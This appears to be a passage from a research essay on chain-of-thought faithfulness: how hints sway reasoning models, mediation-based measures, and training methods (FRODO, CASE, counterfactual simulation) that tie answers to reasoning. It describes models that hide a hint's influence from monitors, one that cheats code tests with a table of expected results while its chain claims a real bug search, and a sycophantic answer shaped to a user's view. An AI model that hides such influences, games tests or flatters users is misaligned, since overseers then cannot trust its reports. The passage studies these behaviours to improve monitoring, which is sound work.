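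The main counterargument is that an overseer needs to see the influence, whatever route it takes. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 11.8% of cases where a misleading hint influenced an open-weight reasoning model, neither the reasoning nor the final reply acknowledged the hint. A monitor that read only the reply would also miss 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it. The paper recommends monitoring internal vectors to catch the cases that neither acknowledges. For these, the natural indirect effect would help show whether the reasoning text is worth checking. If the hint worked through a false claim about the Hohokam in the reasoning, a fact-checker could find the error without knowing that a professor was involved.

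Zaman and Srivastava accept that the mention test is "a useful reporting measure". Much of the remaining disagreement is about which property should be called "faithful". Omissions may be tolerable to someone deciding whether to trust an explanation, but not to someone looking for hidden influences.

Recent evidence also suggests that how much a model needs its chain doesn't determine what it discloses there. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with several families of hints, including ones that a model has to decode. Models often reasoned about a hint openly even when they could have followed it without writing anything about it. The paper suggests that later stages of training may reinforce this habit. It also warns that the habit could disappear if training penalized models for what a monitor found in their chains, since the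 task doesn't require them to mention the hint.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* contains a similar mismatch. On difficult science questions where a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Yet blocking access to the chain shifted Qwen3-8B's answers less. The paper treats this as a fault in the blocking measure, partly because a gradient-based measure gave the opposite ranking. But Qwen3-8B may have depended less on its chain even though it acknowledged the hint more often. Comparing two models isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

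### Training a model to depend on its chain

Paul and colleagues designed a training method, FRODO, to make answers depend more on the reasoning. It uses two small models, one that generates the chain and one that answers from the question and the chain. They train the first model on pairs of chains generated by GPT-3, to make the correct chain more likely than one that is irrelevant or leads to a different answer.

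The answering model learns from three losses. Let $c$ be a correct chain with the right answer $y$, and let $c'$ be a counterfactual chain with a different answer $y'$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{answer}} &= -\log P(y \mid q, c) \\
L_{\text{counterfactual}} &= -\log P(y' \mid q, c') \\
L_{\text{margin}} &= \max\big(0,\; 1 - [h(q, c, y) - h(q, c', y)]\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $h$ is the model's raw score for an answer. The bracketed expression is how much the correct chain raises the score of the right answer, and the third loss is zero once this reaches 1. (The printed formula has a plus sign before the bracket, which would train the effect to shrink, but the paper describes the loss as increasing the margin.) Training minimizes a weighted sum of the three losses.

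In a 3-billion-parameter model, swapping in a counterfactual chain lowered accuracy on StrategyQA by 39.9 points after FRODO training and by 32.2 points after ordinary fine-tuning on chains. On QuaRel, a set of questions about qualitative relationships, the drops were 31.2 and 29.2 points. The model's StrategyQA accuracy without the swap also rose, from 65.1% to 82.1%, which may explain part of the larger drop. Leaving out the counterfactual loss reduced the StrategyQA drop to 34.6 points.

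The counterfactual loss trains the answering model to give a wrong answer when the chain supports one. In the Paris example, the model learns to say "Italian". This makes its answers easier to predict from the chain, but it also makes the model more vulnerable to mistakes in the chain.

*CASE* uses a single model and four kinds of training example:

| Question | Chain and answer | What the model learns from |
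|---|---|---|
| original | correct | chain and answer |
| original | counterfactual | answer only |
| original plus a misleading hint | correct | answer only |
| removed | correct | answer only |

The second kind trains the model to follow a changed chain, while the last two train it to give the same answer when the question changes or disappears. The attention mask applies when the trained model answers.

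Across three models and four datasets, *CASE* scored an average of 37% higher than the best rival method on a combination of four faithfulness measures, with about the same accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, separate tests of the two components show that the mask accounts for most of the change on ARC-Easy:

| Method | Answer changes when the question changes | Answer changes when dots replace the chain |
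|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.8% | 4.2% |
| Training only | 23.0% | 7.8% |
| Mask only | 1.8% | 61.0% |
| Both | 0.2% | 63.6% |

The model therefore learned only a little of the new behaviour, and most of that behaviour came from cutting off access to the question. On StrategyQA, where part of the question stays visible, the method made the first measure worse. Changing the question altered 48.0% of the Llama model's answers, up from 38.2%, and 36.6% of Qwen3-8B's, up from 19.8%. Since the chain's vectors can still carry information past the mask, even the near-zero figures don't establish that the question affects the answer only through the chain's words.

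### Whether a larger indirect effect makes the text more truthful

In the running numerical example, a hint raises the share of supportive chains from 10% to 70%, the NDE is 0.235, and the NIE is 0.21. Suppose training leaves the model's chains unchanged but makes it always answer B after a supportive chain and never after a default one, whatever the question. The NDE falls to zero and the NIE rises to 0.6, but any chain that omitted the professor's influence before training still omits it.

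Training helps readers predict the model's answer from its chain, but not understand why the model wrote that chain. Before training, the hinted model answered B after a quarter of its default chains, and after training it never does.

FRODO and *CASE* are close to this example. In FRODO, one model writes the chain and another learns to depend on it. The model that writes the chain is trained separately, and a manual check of 100 chains found only small gains in relevance, from 74% to 77% on QuaRel and from 54% to 59% on OpenbookQA. In *CASE*, the examples that strengthen the chain's effect don't contribute to the loss on the chain's own words. Neither method directly rewards a model for disclosing a hint.

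Training the writer and the answerer together could have a different result. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own chains and receives a reward for correct answers. In one task, the prompt included a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time, so using it increased the model's reward. In another, models repaired code and could cheat by writing a table of the expected test results, while the chain described a genuine search for the bug.

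The models could read the prompt while generating answers, but three versions of training changed how they learned from the results. One hid the prompt from the answer's tokens during the learning step. Another kept the computation the same but prevented training from strengthening the direct connection between the prompt and the answer. A third let only the chain's tokens shape the update. If a model can't easily learn to use the professor's guess directly in its answer, writing the guess into the chain becomes a better way to earn the reward.

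The paper reports that these changes made shortcuts and cheating more visible in the chains and, in some settings, made models less susceptible to wrong hints. This is the best evidence that strengthening the indirect path can make the text more informative, but it comes from models with at most 12 billion parameters. The mechanism also doesn't guarantee that the chain will state the guess in plain language, because a model could earn the reward by storing the guess in the vectors at unrelated words.

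A more direct approach is to reward chains for disclosing a hint's influence. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave a second model a hinted question, along with the first model's chain and answer, and asked it to predict what the first model would answer without the hint. They rewarded chains that made this prediction succeed. When a chain failed, the first model rewrote it to state the hint's influence and was trained on the new version. On a set of logic questions, the share of influenced answers that the second model identified rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

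The improvement depended on the kind of hint. For Qwen3-235B, a combined score for catching influence and avoiding false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for hints that favour an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints that argue against one. Hase and Potts wanted the training to make models admit when they deferred to hints, not to make them resist hints.

In one case, someone asked whether it was wrong to eat the last donut when their husband had said he was saving it, and added that they thought it wasn't. Before training, the model called the matter minor and answered no, without saying that the user's opinion had influenced it. After training, it wrote that most people would consider the act unacceptable, but that it would adjust its response "to align with your perspective", and so answered no. Both chains end by stating the answer the user suggested. If the model copies its final answer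 from that line, splicing in either chain would give about the same natural indirect effect, even though only the second chain gives the user's opinion as the reason for the answer.
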